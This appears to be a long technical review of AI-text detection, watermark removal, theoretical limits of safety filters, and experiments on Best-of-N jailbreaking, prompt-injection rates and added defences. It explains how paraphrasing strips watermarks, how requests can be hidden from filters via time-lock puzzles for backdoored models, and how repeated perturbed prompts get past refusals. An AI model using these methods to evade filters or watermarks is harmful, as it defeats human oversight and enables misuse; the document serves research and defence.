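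Suppose a model differs from people only in choosing "grey" over "overcast" 60% of the time instead of 50%. One choice has a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1 and is only weak evidence of who wrote the text. A detector that flags texts with more than 55% "grey" is wrong about 16% of the time after 100 independent choices and about 2% after 400. If the model's rate were 55%, TV would be halved, and a detector with its threshold moved to 52.5% would need 400 and 1,600 choices to reach the same error rates.

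Sentences in a document are not independent, so Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to text in which sentences on the same topic depend on each other. The stronger the dependence, the more samples are needed. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that independent samples are often unavailable, since a teacher can't ask a student to write several essays for one assignment. Schnell sees no contradiction between the two theorems. The bound applies to whatever text the detector has, and more text can raise the total variation distance between human and machine writing. More text can't make the best detector worse, but its error is not guaranteed to fall to zero without assumptions about how the texts differ.

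In practice, whether detection succeeds depends largely on who controls the amount of text. A person who submits one short essay or product review gives the detector little evidence. Someone running a propaganda campaign can publish 400 posts from 400 accounts, which leaves an investigator who can't link the accounts with one post from each. But an attacker who needs a novel, a thesis or one account with years of posts can't keep the text short. Mixing in human sentences also helps the attacker, because pooling samples works only if they share a source. And if a paraphraser halves the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text for each passage, the detector needs about four times as many passages.

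Another objection is that computers choose words with pseudorandom numbers, which a formula generates from a starting value called a seed. In principle, this limits a model's possible outputs to a tiny set that people would almost never write, so TV is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Sadasivan and colleagues answered that no detector with realistic computing power can exploit this without knowing the seed, and that the bound for such detectors barely changes. A watermark avoids this problem by giving the detector a secret.

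### The green-list test

The best-known text watermark comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023). Before the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), the software uses the preceding token and a secret key to seed a random number generator. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green" list, containing a share g of all tokens, and a "red" list. The software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often. The lists change with the preceding token, so readers see no pattern.

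To test a text, someone with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green words. They don't need the model. In a text of T words written without the watermark, about gT should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of sqrt(T g (1 − g)). If G words are green, the test score is

z = (G − gT) / sqrt(T g (1 − g)),

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. With g = 0.5:

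| Text | Green words | Expected by chance | z | Chance of so high a score without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, 75% green | 150 | 100 | 7.1 | less than 1 in a trillion |
| 200 words, rewritten to 55% green | 110 | 100 | 1.4 | about 8% |
| 2,000 words, 55% green | 1,100 | 1,000 | 4.5 | about 4 in a million |

If a fifth of the words in a rewrite keep their original colours and the rest are green by chance, 55% of the words will be green (0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 50%). Replacing a word can also change the colour of the next word, because each word's green list depends on the word before it.

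The third row shows the same effect of length as the reply to Sadasivan and colleagues. If a share q of the words is green, reaching a score of z takes about z² g(1 − g)/(q − g)² words. With g = 50% and a cautious threshold of z = 4, that is 1,600 words at 55% green and 10,000 words at 52%. At 50% green, no length is enough. The formula treats words as independent, so a text that repeats one phrase many times can get a misleading score unless the tester counts each repeated pair of words only once.

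### Can a watermark survive any rewriting?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a strong watermark as one that no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without making the output clearly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive specified changes, such as a limited number of edits. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions, even if the key stays secret and the attacker doesn't know which scheme the developer uses.

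The proof doesn't require the attacker to preserve the text's meaning. A cheating student, for example, is happy with any essay that would get the same grade. The proof assumes the attacker has a "quality oracle", which measures how well a text answers the original prompt, and a "perturbation oracle", which makes a small random change that has a reasonable chance of keeping the quality. The attacker makes one change after another and discards any that make the text worse than the original.

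The attack is a random walk through the set of good answers. If the walk mixes well, meaning that its position after enough steps hardly depends on where it started, then the final text is almost independent of the watermark key. A usable watermark test must rarely flag texts unrelated to its key, to avoid false accusations. The final text therefore escapes detection with a probability close to 1 minus the false-positive rate. Making the test more sensitive wouldn't fix this, because it would also flag more human texts.

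If f is the false-positive rate, the main theorem gives the attacker a success probability of about (1 − f)/2, or 45% when f is 10%. The factor of one-half appears because the theorem assumes good mixing only for texts of at least median quality. If good mixing is assumed for nearly all texts, the probability rises to nearly 1 − f. The number of changes is at most proportional to the mixing time divided by the probability that a change preserves quality.

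Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the attack on three text watermarks for Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. They lowered each one's average detection score below the usual threshold for 5% significance, with a small loss of quality. The model that made the changes was far weaker than Llama. GPT-4 compared 40 texts that the weaker model wrote by itself with Llama's versions, and rated Llama's much better every time. The attacker doesn't need a model as good as the watermarked one, but does need a good judge of quality.

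*Disappearing Ink* (2025) disputes the assumption about judging quality for computer code. It argues that a quality oracle for code would have to check whether a program does exactly what the prompt asked, a task closely tied to the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs. This is a fair objection to the proof, though a real attacker might settle for a program that passes its tests. But it doesn't make watermarks in code safe. The paper mainly studies obfuscation, which rewrites a program into a form that is hard to read but behaves the same. An attacker who uses rewriting rules that always preserve behaviour doesn't need a quality oracle.

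The mixing assumption seems more doubtful. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) points out that the walk must be able to reach every good answer from every other. Small edits might not turn one good essay into a very different one without passing through bad versions, which the attacker discards. Even if the walk mixes, the theorem gives no figure for how long that takes, and an attacker without the detector doesn't know when to stop. But the attacker doesn't need full mixing. In the green-list example, getting from 75% green to 55% is enough, even if the result still resembles the original.

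Some tasks leave little room to change a text without making it worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack fails when a prompt has only one correct answer, but watermarking is also impossible in that case because the model has no choice of output. Translation allows some variation, but *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) reports that paraphrases of translations were often poor in preliminary tests. Better paraphrasers could change that, and Zhang and colleagues expect progress in AI to help attackers more than defenders, since checking a text is usually easier than writing it.

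Designers of recent watermarks mostly aim for the weak kind. *CORE-BREW* (2026) acknowledges that aggressive rewriting can eventually destroy most watermarks based on word choice, including its own, which is designed to survive moderate edits. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) considers only attackers whose models are weaker than the provider's, because an attacker with an equally good model could use it to write the text without a watermark. This restriction is reasonable for testing a watermark, but it leaves out more of the people a watermark is supposed to catch as good unwatermarked models become easier to get.

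### Filters that see only the answer

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, ask whether a filter can enforce a rule about what a text means, such as a ban on malicious software. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can correctly sort every program into harmful and harmless. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because they have limited memory. Antivirus companies face a similar problem and still catch a lot of malware.

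The second argument covers texts of limited length. If a model can follow instructions to encode its answer, and the user can decode it, the encoded answer is as harmful as the plain one. For any permitted answer and any forbidden answer, some code turns the forbidden one into the permitted one. A filter that checks only the answer, without information about which codes the user can decode, cannot rule out that a bread recipe is an encoded weapon recipe, so it can guarantee safety only by blocking every answer.

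The proof allows any code, which makes it weaker in practice. A codebook made to turn one weapon recipe into one bread recipe would contain the weapon recipe, so its owner would gain nothing from the attack. An attacker who doesn't yet have the answer needs a general method such as encryption, whose output usually looks like gibberish, and a filter can block gibberish with some false positives. The model must also apply the code without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues note that their strict result doesn't cover filters that see the request and the answer together, like the later Anthropic classifier that scores both.

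Splitting a task is harder to rule out. Glukhov and colleagues describe a mosaic prompt, in which a user asks for harmless-looking parts in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. A filter that judges each conversation separately never checks the combined result. Even a model limited to two answers could leak a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests, which account-level monitoring could easily detect. Realistic mosaics need far fewer requests, but the user must already know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and use tools such as access controls and user monitoring.

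### Filters weaker than the model

Companies usually want a filter that uses much less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can be enough to defeat a filter on requests.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In a standard puzzle, the solver must find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. The only known way for an outsider to do this is to start with r and square t times, taking the remainder each time. Extra computers don't help because each step needs the previous result. The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 7 × 11 = 77, an outsider squares ten times. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, gets a remainder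 of 4, and finds the answer, 2^4 = 16, at once. With huge primes and a large t, the difference can be hours of computing.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the solution to such a puzzle unlocks it. The encrypted request looks like random bits. The attacker has a simple language model write an innocent prompt, using those bits in place of its usual random numbers. The result is practically indistinguishable from any other innocent prompt by that model. The large model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and carries out the hidden request, but a filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't detect it. A filter that blocked all such prompts would also block innocent ones.

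The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe, and that the filter is much faster than the model. It also requires a model that looks for hidden requests and obeys them. Ball and colleagues build one for the proof and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. An ordinary model would answer the innocent prompt. An attacker could try to explain to the model how to decode the request, but the filter would see the explanation. The theorem is therefore most relevant to a model that someone has secretly trained to respond to hidden signals. Ball and colleagues give stronger versions for that case, in which the model and the attacker share a secret key or the model has a public key. In these versions, hidden requests get past even filters with more computing power than the model, as long as the filters can't break the encryption.

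Ball and colleagues defend the contrived construction by pointing to cryptography, where weaknesses that first seemed artificial have led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that cost over $60 million in 2016. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on a filter to control an untrusted model, but it provides little evidence of how often current filters fail against ordinary users.

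Ball and colleagues also proved a result about filters on answers, using a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. The result depends largely on their definition of harm, which counts an answer as harmful if solving a puzzle hidden in it reveals something harmful. This definition might fit a business plan whose bad effects nobody can foresee, but it poorly describes clear weapon instructions. Ball and colleagues note that filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognise.

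Ball and colleagues show that rewording every prompt before the model sees it does not destroy a hidden request protected by a watermark that survives the rewording. But if thorough paraphrasing removes any watermark, it may also remove hidden requests, which would help the defender as long as honest requests keep their meaning.

### What worst-case proofs leave open

Most of the theorems about filters apply to those that see only text. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, and *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) likewise argues that external filters miss a rich source of information by ignoring the model's internal activity. Anthropic's deployed system already includes a check on internal activity, so the theorems about external filters don't directly cover it. That doesn't make the system provably safe, and Glukhov and colleagues expect guarantees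 for such methods to be hard to establish.

A theorem in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026) shows that, under its formal assumptions, whether a perfect filter can exist depends only on the rule it must enforce. If a rule allows no perfect filter, neither a better design nor using another language model as the filter can produce one. But the theorem sets no minimum above zero for the average error, so a filter can still be accurate enough for ordinary use.

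The two arguments from Glukhov and colleagues show that a filter must make some mistakes, but not how many, or how hard it is for an attacker to find one. Ball and colleagues show that an attacker can make successful prompts with little computation, and that a filter which accepts innocent prompts will let nearly all of the attacker's prompts through, but only if the model obeys hidden requests. For other models, none of these theorems rules out a filter that lets through only one attempt in a million. An attacker making independent attempts against such a filter would need about 700,000 for an even chance of success.

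## Experiments: Best-of-N sampling against models

### The 2024 test

Models from 2024 produced harmful answers after far fewer attempts than that. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent 159 harmful requests from HarmBench to eight text models, trying each request up to 10,000 times. Before every attempt, a program randomly changed the request's spelling and capitalization but kept it readable. Attempts on a request stopped when GPT-4o, acting as judge, flagged an answer as harmful. The researchers then checked every flagged answer by hand.

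Best-of-N sampling succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its lowest success rate was about half, with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once in plain words succeeded on only one of 159 requests (0.6%) with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none with Gemini 1.5 Pro. More than half of the successes with the GPT and Claude models came within the first 100 attempts, compared with 22–30% with the Gemini models. After 100 attempts, the success rate was 50% for GPT-4o and 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

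Hughes and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete, though they report that most successes were comprehensive. They also switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, because an attacker would do the same.

The attack also worked with images and speech. For images, the program drew the request as text in random sizes, colours and positions. For speech, it varied features such as speed, pitch and background noise. With up to 7,200 attempts per request, the image attack succeeded on 56% of the listed requests for GPT-4o and 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the speech attack succeeded on 59% to 87% across four audio models. The NeurIPS version (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) keeps the figures of 89% and 78% and reports that the attack also works on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model.

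### Why altered requests beat repeated ones

To find out how much of this comes from repetition alone, Hughes and colleagues also sent the plain requests 500 times at temperature 1. After 500 attempts, altered copies had broken 24% of the list on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 3.5 times the rate for plain repetition. The paper reports 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 22 and 3.5 times the plain rate. These two labels are probably swapped, because GPT-4o had the higher rate at both 100 and 10,000 attempts. Plain repetition therefore broke only about 7% of the list on Gemini and about 3% and 19% on the other two.

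They suggest that altered copies work better because the changes add randomness to the model's answers. But randomness alone can't be the reason. As Biroli points out, when every attempt uses a new copy, the chance of success depends only on p averaged over all the copies, so random changes can help only by raising that average. This is easy when the model nearly always refuses the plain request, because its p is close to zero and a change can hardly lower it.

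Suppose a plain request has a probability p = 0.01% of succeeding on each attempt. Sending it 500 times gives a 5% chance of at least one success. If one altered copy in 50 has a 30% chance of working and the other 49 have none, the average p is 0.6%, and sending 500 different altered copies gives a 95% chance.

Hughes and colleagues also repeated the whole attack at temperature 0, where sampling adds almost no variation. For text, the final success rate fell by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Lowering the temperature is therefore a weak defence, since the altered spelling supplies most of the variation. The drop was larger for speech, which they suspect is because audio models filter their input heavily, which would remove some of the variation.

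The researchers found no pattern in which changes worked. The successful changes had no clear relation to the content of the request, and models shown lists of successful and failed prompts did not identify any difference between them. Asking a model to describe a list is a fairly weak test, so a pattern could still exist. If there is none, defenders cannot block the attack by filtering for a signature that successful prompts share.

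The difficulty of the requests was much more consistent across models. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each one took, the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The exception was a model trained with circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers. Its ranking correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5 with the others, which suggests that it protects against different things. A list with more of the hard requests would have lowered the success rates for all the ordinary models, so rates from papers that use different lists are hard to compare.

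Random changes also combine well with other attacks. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a long prefix of example dialogues alone succeeded on 6.3% of the requests. Adding random changes raised this to 74% in 274 attempts. Random changes without the prefix needed about 6,000 attempts to reach the same rate.

### Forecasting 10,000 attempts from 1,000

The success rates roughly followed a power law, for the reasons explained in the theory above. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve −log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b) to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the final rates. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text at 10,000 attempts, and by 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for speech at 7,200 attempts. The average error across all forecasts was 4.6 points.

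The forecasts were accurate enough to plan a test with, but they were consistently too low for the models that the attack broke most often. A curve that steepens, as Biroli measured on small open models, would produce such underestimates.

On Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, the checking procedure instead made the measured curve seem to level off near the end, as if some requests were unbreakable. The program stopped trying a request once it flagged an answer. If a person then rejected that answer, the request counted as unbroken, even though more attempts might have succeeded. The hand check kept false successes out of the results but made some final rates slightly too low.

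### How many successes are real

Most later studies rely on automated judges without checking every success by hand, so the judge's false positives add up over many attempts, as they did in Biroli's tests. The table shows how often a judge with independent errors would count a request as broken even though the model never gave a harmful answer.

| Judge's false-positive rate | 1 answer | 100 answers | 10,000 answers |
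|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

A judge that is right on 99% of harmless answers could still make a perfectly safe model appear to fail on 63% of prompts if each prompt is sampled 100 times.

The same thing happens when a judge gives numerical scores and the tester keeps the highest-scoring answer. Suppose 100 answers are all nearly worthless, with a true score of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Because the true scores are equal, the tester keeps the answer that the judge overrated most. Its score will typically be about 0.6, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the true score and high enough to pass a threshold of 0.5.

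Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, published in October, show how large the effect can be. They sent 50 unchanged requests from AdvBench to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and collected 100 answers to each at temperature 0.8, the default setting of the software they used. The measured success rate depended on the judge:

| Method of judging | Requests with at least one success in 100 answers |
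|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the authors | about 42% |

With one answer per request, none of the three automated methods counted any successes on this model. So if the informal reading is roughly right, resampling produced harmful answers to many of the requests. But the keyword check alone would have counted more than twice as many. Some of the answers it passed were incoherent text containing words from the request.

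Subtracting a fixed amount from a published success rate doesn't correct for a lenient judge, because the gap between judges varies by attack. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three models and found that the choice of judge determined which attack looked best. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96% of the time by the keyword check but 2.7% by the language-model judge. Of 50 selected answers they examined from one model, 31 were just translations of the request back into English. The trained classifier gave the translation attack a 63% success rate and an attack based on nested science-fiction stories 0%, while the language-model judge gave the story attack 37%.

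Stronger judges disagree as well. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a safety classifier with a language model given a written rubric, using requests disguised as computer code. It found gaps of up to 40 percentage points between the two, in both directions. The classifier tended to flag exchanges that repeated the harmful request, even when the answer contained nothing harmful. In Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), five recent models from different companies judged the same 6,840 attempts that an earlier automated judge had flagged. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of them harmful, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20% harmful.

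Franco counted a success only when at least four of the five judges agreed. This helps most if the judges make different mistakes. If two judges each wrongly flag 1% of harmless answers independently, both will flag a given harmless answer only 0.01% of the time, but judges trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes. Against Claude Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 55% of apparent successes from a method that rewrites a request once, without feedback, but only 15.5% of those from a method that could draw up to 96 answers per request. Selecting from more attempts would be expected to produce more false successes, though other differences between the methods may have contributed.

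The original Best-of-N results are less vulnerable to this criticism than most, because people read the flagged answers. A partial replication by Zhang and colleagues is less reliable. They used the same kind of random text changes to make 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests on three open models from 2024. At least one attempt succeeded for 89% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, 92% on Qwen2.5 7B and 62% on Gemma 2 9B. Individual attempts succeeded 11%, 17% and 4% of the time, respectively.

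The judge was GPT-5-mini, which had been compared with human labels, though not on Best-of-N answers. For 38% of the requests to Gemma, it flagged none of the 100 answers, so its false-positive rate was probably no higher than about 1%. But false positives at a rate of 1% could by themselves produce a result close to Gemma's 62%. They can't explain the 89% and 92%, or most of the individual flags on Gemma, so the attack clearly works. The exact figure for Gemma needs to be checked by hand.

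### Whether a successful prompt works again

A Best-of-N attack stops once a prompt has worked. Hughes and colleagues sent such prompts again, 100 times each, at temperature 1. On average, the answers were harmful 46% of the time for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 45% for Claude 3 Opus, 24% for GPT-4o and about 15% for the two Gemini models. At temperature 0 the averages were slightly higher, and individual prompts tended to work either nearly every time or almost never.

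The paper's conclusion that the attack exploits randomness and does not discover reliable prompts is only partly right. The successful prompts had a repeat rate of 15–46%, far above the success rate of a typical attempt on these models, so they were better than average as well as lucky.

How much an attacker gains by reusing a successful copy depends on the model. A copy that has succeeded once is likely to be one of the better ones, and its expected success rate on the next try is the average of p² divided by the average of p, where p is each copy's success rate. With Biroli's fitted parameters, this is about 33% for a typical request on Llama 3.1 8B and about 5% on Gemma 2 9B. Biroli varied the requests by adding random noise to the models' numerical representation of them, not by changing their spelling. On Llama, some copies are much better than others, so an attacker who finds one benefits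 from continuing to use it. On Gemma, no copy of a typical request succeeds more than about 7% of the time, so a success is mostly luck and reusing the prompt gains little.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue that unreliable prompts make published success rates misleading. They count a jailbreak as successful only if a judge gives a harmful verdict in all k evaluations. They tested five open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, against Best-of-N and three attacks that revise their prompts after failures. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations of attack, model and judge. The largest drop was for Best-of-N against Llama 3.1 70B. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

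Most of the drop comes from the judge. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, so that it gave the same verdict each time, the drop disappeared. When they raised the temperature to 1, the rate for one attack under the ten-verdict rule fell from 86% to 32%. This is a good reason to run judges at temperature 0 and to report the setting, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would give the harmful answer again. The test set also had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moves the result by 10 percentage points.

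Whether ten successes in a row is the right standard depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs one answer can stop after the first success. Even a prompt that works 30% of the time produces another harmful answer after about three attempts on average, although its chance of working ten times in a row is 0.0006%. Reliability matters more to someone who wants to publish a prompt for others or use it in an automated system where nobody checks the answers. Such an attacker can screen prompts for reliability. When Monteuuis and colleagues kept only prompts that had passed ten times during the search, the later ten-verdict success rate was 12 to 30 points higher than without screening.

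Testers can also make the opposite mistake and count one attempt a hundred times. Zhang and colleagues found they had done this in part of an early experiment. The prompt and random seed were fixed and the temperature was 0, so the hundred answers to each request differed only because of small numerical effects. They raised the temperature to 1, reran everything, and recommended checking for this mistake by dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of attempts. In their main results, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A low ratio does not always indicate a mistake, since a filter that blocks every attempt returns the same refusal each time.

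### Whether the answers are any good

A judge can mark an answer as harmful even when it is of little use. Zhang and colleagues took the successful attacks from a test with an added defence and graded the answers on a three-level scale, whose top level required operationally useful details. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded on 67 of 100 requests, but only 24 had an answer at the top level. On Gemma 2 9B, it succeeded on 15 requests, and only 1 had an answer at the top level. The top-level counts are lower bounds, because the team graded only answers that the first judge had marked as harmful.

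Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable, as the two disguises tried on Claude Opus 4 did, because the model must decode a disguise or follow long, strange instructions while working on the actual problem. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured this loss in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers, to multiple-choice tests that mainly covered biology, and compared accuracy with and without each jailbreak. To imitate an attacker who tunes the prompt, they tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best result.

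Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy when jailbroken. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. One reason was that stronger models could decode disguised prompts that weaker ones could not. In a sample of transcripts, success at decoding correlated with accuracy on the question at 0.79. Longer jailbreaks generally reduced accuracy more, and accuracy fell further on questions that needed a lot of reasoning than on questions of recall.

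Some attacks barely reduce a model's performance. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that gets past a classifier, leaves the question unchanged, and it lowered Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. The random spelling changes in Best-of-N sampling leave the request readable, so they probably also have little effect on a strong model's performance, although Zhu and colleagues did not test Best-of-N.

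They conclude that developers should no longer count on jailbreaks to make a strong model's answers worse. This is convincing for single questions, but long tasks may be different because small errors add up. In a preliminary test using a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average.

### Newer models

Simple text changes still worked on at least one commercial model from 2025. Feng and colleagues measured a success rate of 93% on GPT-4.1-mini with one automated judge and 88.6% with a second judge. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model and, unlike in the 2024 test, nobody checked each success by hand, but the rates are too high for the attack to have stopped working.

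The largest Anthropic models of 2026 are considerably harder to break this way. Franco tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests, each in six fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play. By the four-of-five rule, 0.17% of the attempts succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. In 2024, 100 attempts per request broke Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 41% of the list, which requires an average success rate of at least 0.5% per attempt.

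If further disguises succeeded at the same average rates, 100 attempts would break at most 16% of Franco's requests on Opus 4.8 and 4% on Fable 5. The comparison is rough, because Franco's requests cover a wider range of harms and the panel of judges was strict. Developers can also train against well-known disguises more easily than against random changes. The calculation gives no useful limit for 10,000 attempts, so an attacker who made that many might still break most of the requests.

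More elaborate attacks succeeded more often. A program that rewrote the request in response to refusals succeeded on 8.5% of the requests with Opus 4.8 and 5.0% with Fable 5, usually within one or two revisions. Rewording each request once, persuasively and without feedback, succeeded on 3.0% with Opus 4.8 and 0.4% with Fable 5.

The later Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 both with feedback (8.8%) and without it (7.6%). Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase. But in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards around it, also gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

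Some developers now publish success rates by number of attempts, but mostly for prompt injection. This usually means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or document, so that it acts against its user's wishes. The attacker's goal differs from that of a jailbreak, but the statistics of repeated attempts are the same. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every case had been equally hard, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time, but some cases are much harder than others, as with harmful requests.

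Attack success depends at least as much on the task as on the model. VentureBeat took figures for Opus 4.6 from its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, though the per-attempt probability could still be as high as about 1.5%. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. Added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

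More recent models have improved, though unevenly. In a test of browsing agents without added safeguards, Anthropic measured attack success rates of 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.7% for Opus 5, both with extended reasoning. The rate was 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% for the more powerful Mythos 5.

Such figures are hard to compare across companies. In a review of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 on two others. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, from a test with known attacks, and Google published no prompt-injection benchmark for Gemini 3. A model with a single score of 5% might fail on the same 5% of cases however often an attacker tries, or it might be like Opus 4.5, which failed on 63% within 100 attempts.

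## Experiments: repeated and automated attempts against added defences

Developers often supplement a model's refusal training with other defences, such as instructions to check each request, separate classifiers, training against known attacks or more time to reason. Many of these stop nearly every attack when each gets one attempt. In laboratory tests that allow many attempts, some fail on most requests, and a defence's design can matter more to how well it holds up than the share of single attempts it stops.

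### Checking and answering in one step

SAGE, a defence published in 2025, prompts the model to assess whether a request is harmful before responding. Its developers reported that it stopped 99% of attacks on average. The model writes the assessment and the answer in a single generation, and Zhang and colleagues identify this as a weakness against repeated attempts.

The model samples its assessment in the same way as its answer. If the assessment ends in a refusal, the attacker can resend the same prompt, and the new assessment may reach a different verdict. Resending does not help against a separate check that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt.

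Suppose a self-check wrongly passes any harmful request 2% of the time, and the model then gives a harmful answer half the time. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success, so 100 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Suppose instead that a separate check always passes the same 2% of harmful requests and always blocks the other 98%. A single attempt still succeeds 1% of the time on average, but 100 identical attempts at each request get harmful answers to only 2% of the requests.

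To measure this effect, Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests for every combination of defence and model, using four open models from 2024. They disguised each request as computer code and kept the prompt the same across all 100 attempts. They ran everything at temperature 1 and again at temperature 0, where sampling adds almost no variation. The table gives the number of requests broken at least once at each temperature, with temperature 1 first.

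| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 → 83 | 98 → 86 | 97 → 74 | 95 → 81 |
| Same model checks and answers in one generation (SAGE) | 59 → 16 | 17 → 1 | 12 → 0 | 25 → 14 |
| Same model checks its answer in a second call (LLM Self Defense) | 88 → 43 | 97 → 77 | 58 → 31 | not tested |
| Separate model checks the request (SelfDefend) | 21 → 13 | 20 → 16 | 21 → 17 | 18 → 15 |
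| Separate classifier checks the request (LlamaGuard 3) | 9 → 6 | 9 → 7 | 10 → 9 | not tested |

On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the sampling cut SAGE's losses by 73%, compared with 38% for SelfDefend and 14% with no defence. SAGE's losses also fell by the largest share on the other models, although on the 70B model its difference from SelfDefend could be due to chance. LLM Self Defense was less sensitive to sampling than SAGE, which suggests that combining the check with the answer matters more than which model does the checking.

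SelfDefend always ran its checking model at temperature 0, so changing the main model's temperature could not affect the checking model's verdicts. This design therefore determines the direction of the result but not its size.

A separate check can be the weaker defence. At temperature 1, fewer requests got past SAGE than past SelfDefend on Qwen and Gemma. With SAGE, those two models usually acted on their own assessments and refused in 97% of attempts. Llama 3.1 8B often treated writing the assessment as the task itself and refused in only 33%.

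Making the model finish its assessment with an explicit verdict raised the number of broken requests from 22 to 86 on Qwen and from 8 to 37 on Gemma, although Zhang and colleagues had predicted that it would help.

### Why a 99.8% stopping rate can mislead

Within 100 attempts per request, attacks on Gemma succeeded for 12 requests against SAGE and 10 against LlamaGuard 3. A test with one attempt per request would make SAGE look almost twenty times safer, because 99.8% of single attempts against it failed, compared with 95.6% against LlamaGuard.

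About 23 of the 10,000 attempts against SAGE succeeded, across 12 requests, an average of roughly two successes per request. About 444 attempts succeeded against the LlamaGuard classifier, but on only 10 requests, an average of roughly 44 each.

The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to rank the two defences, since the count moved from 15 to 8 when Zhang and colleagues repeated an earlier SAGE test on Gemma. The two percentages are also shares of attempts that failed for any reason. LlamaGuard itself blocked 92.5% of attempts, and the model refused some of the rest. SAGE has no separate blocking step, so all its refusals came from the model.

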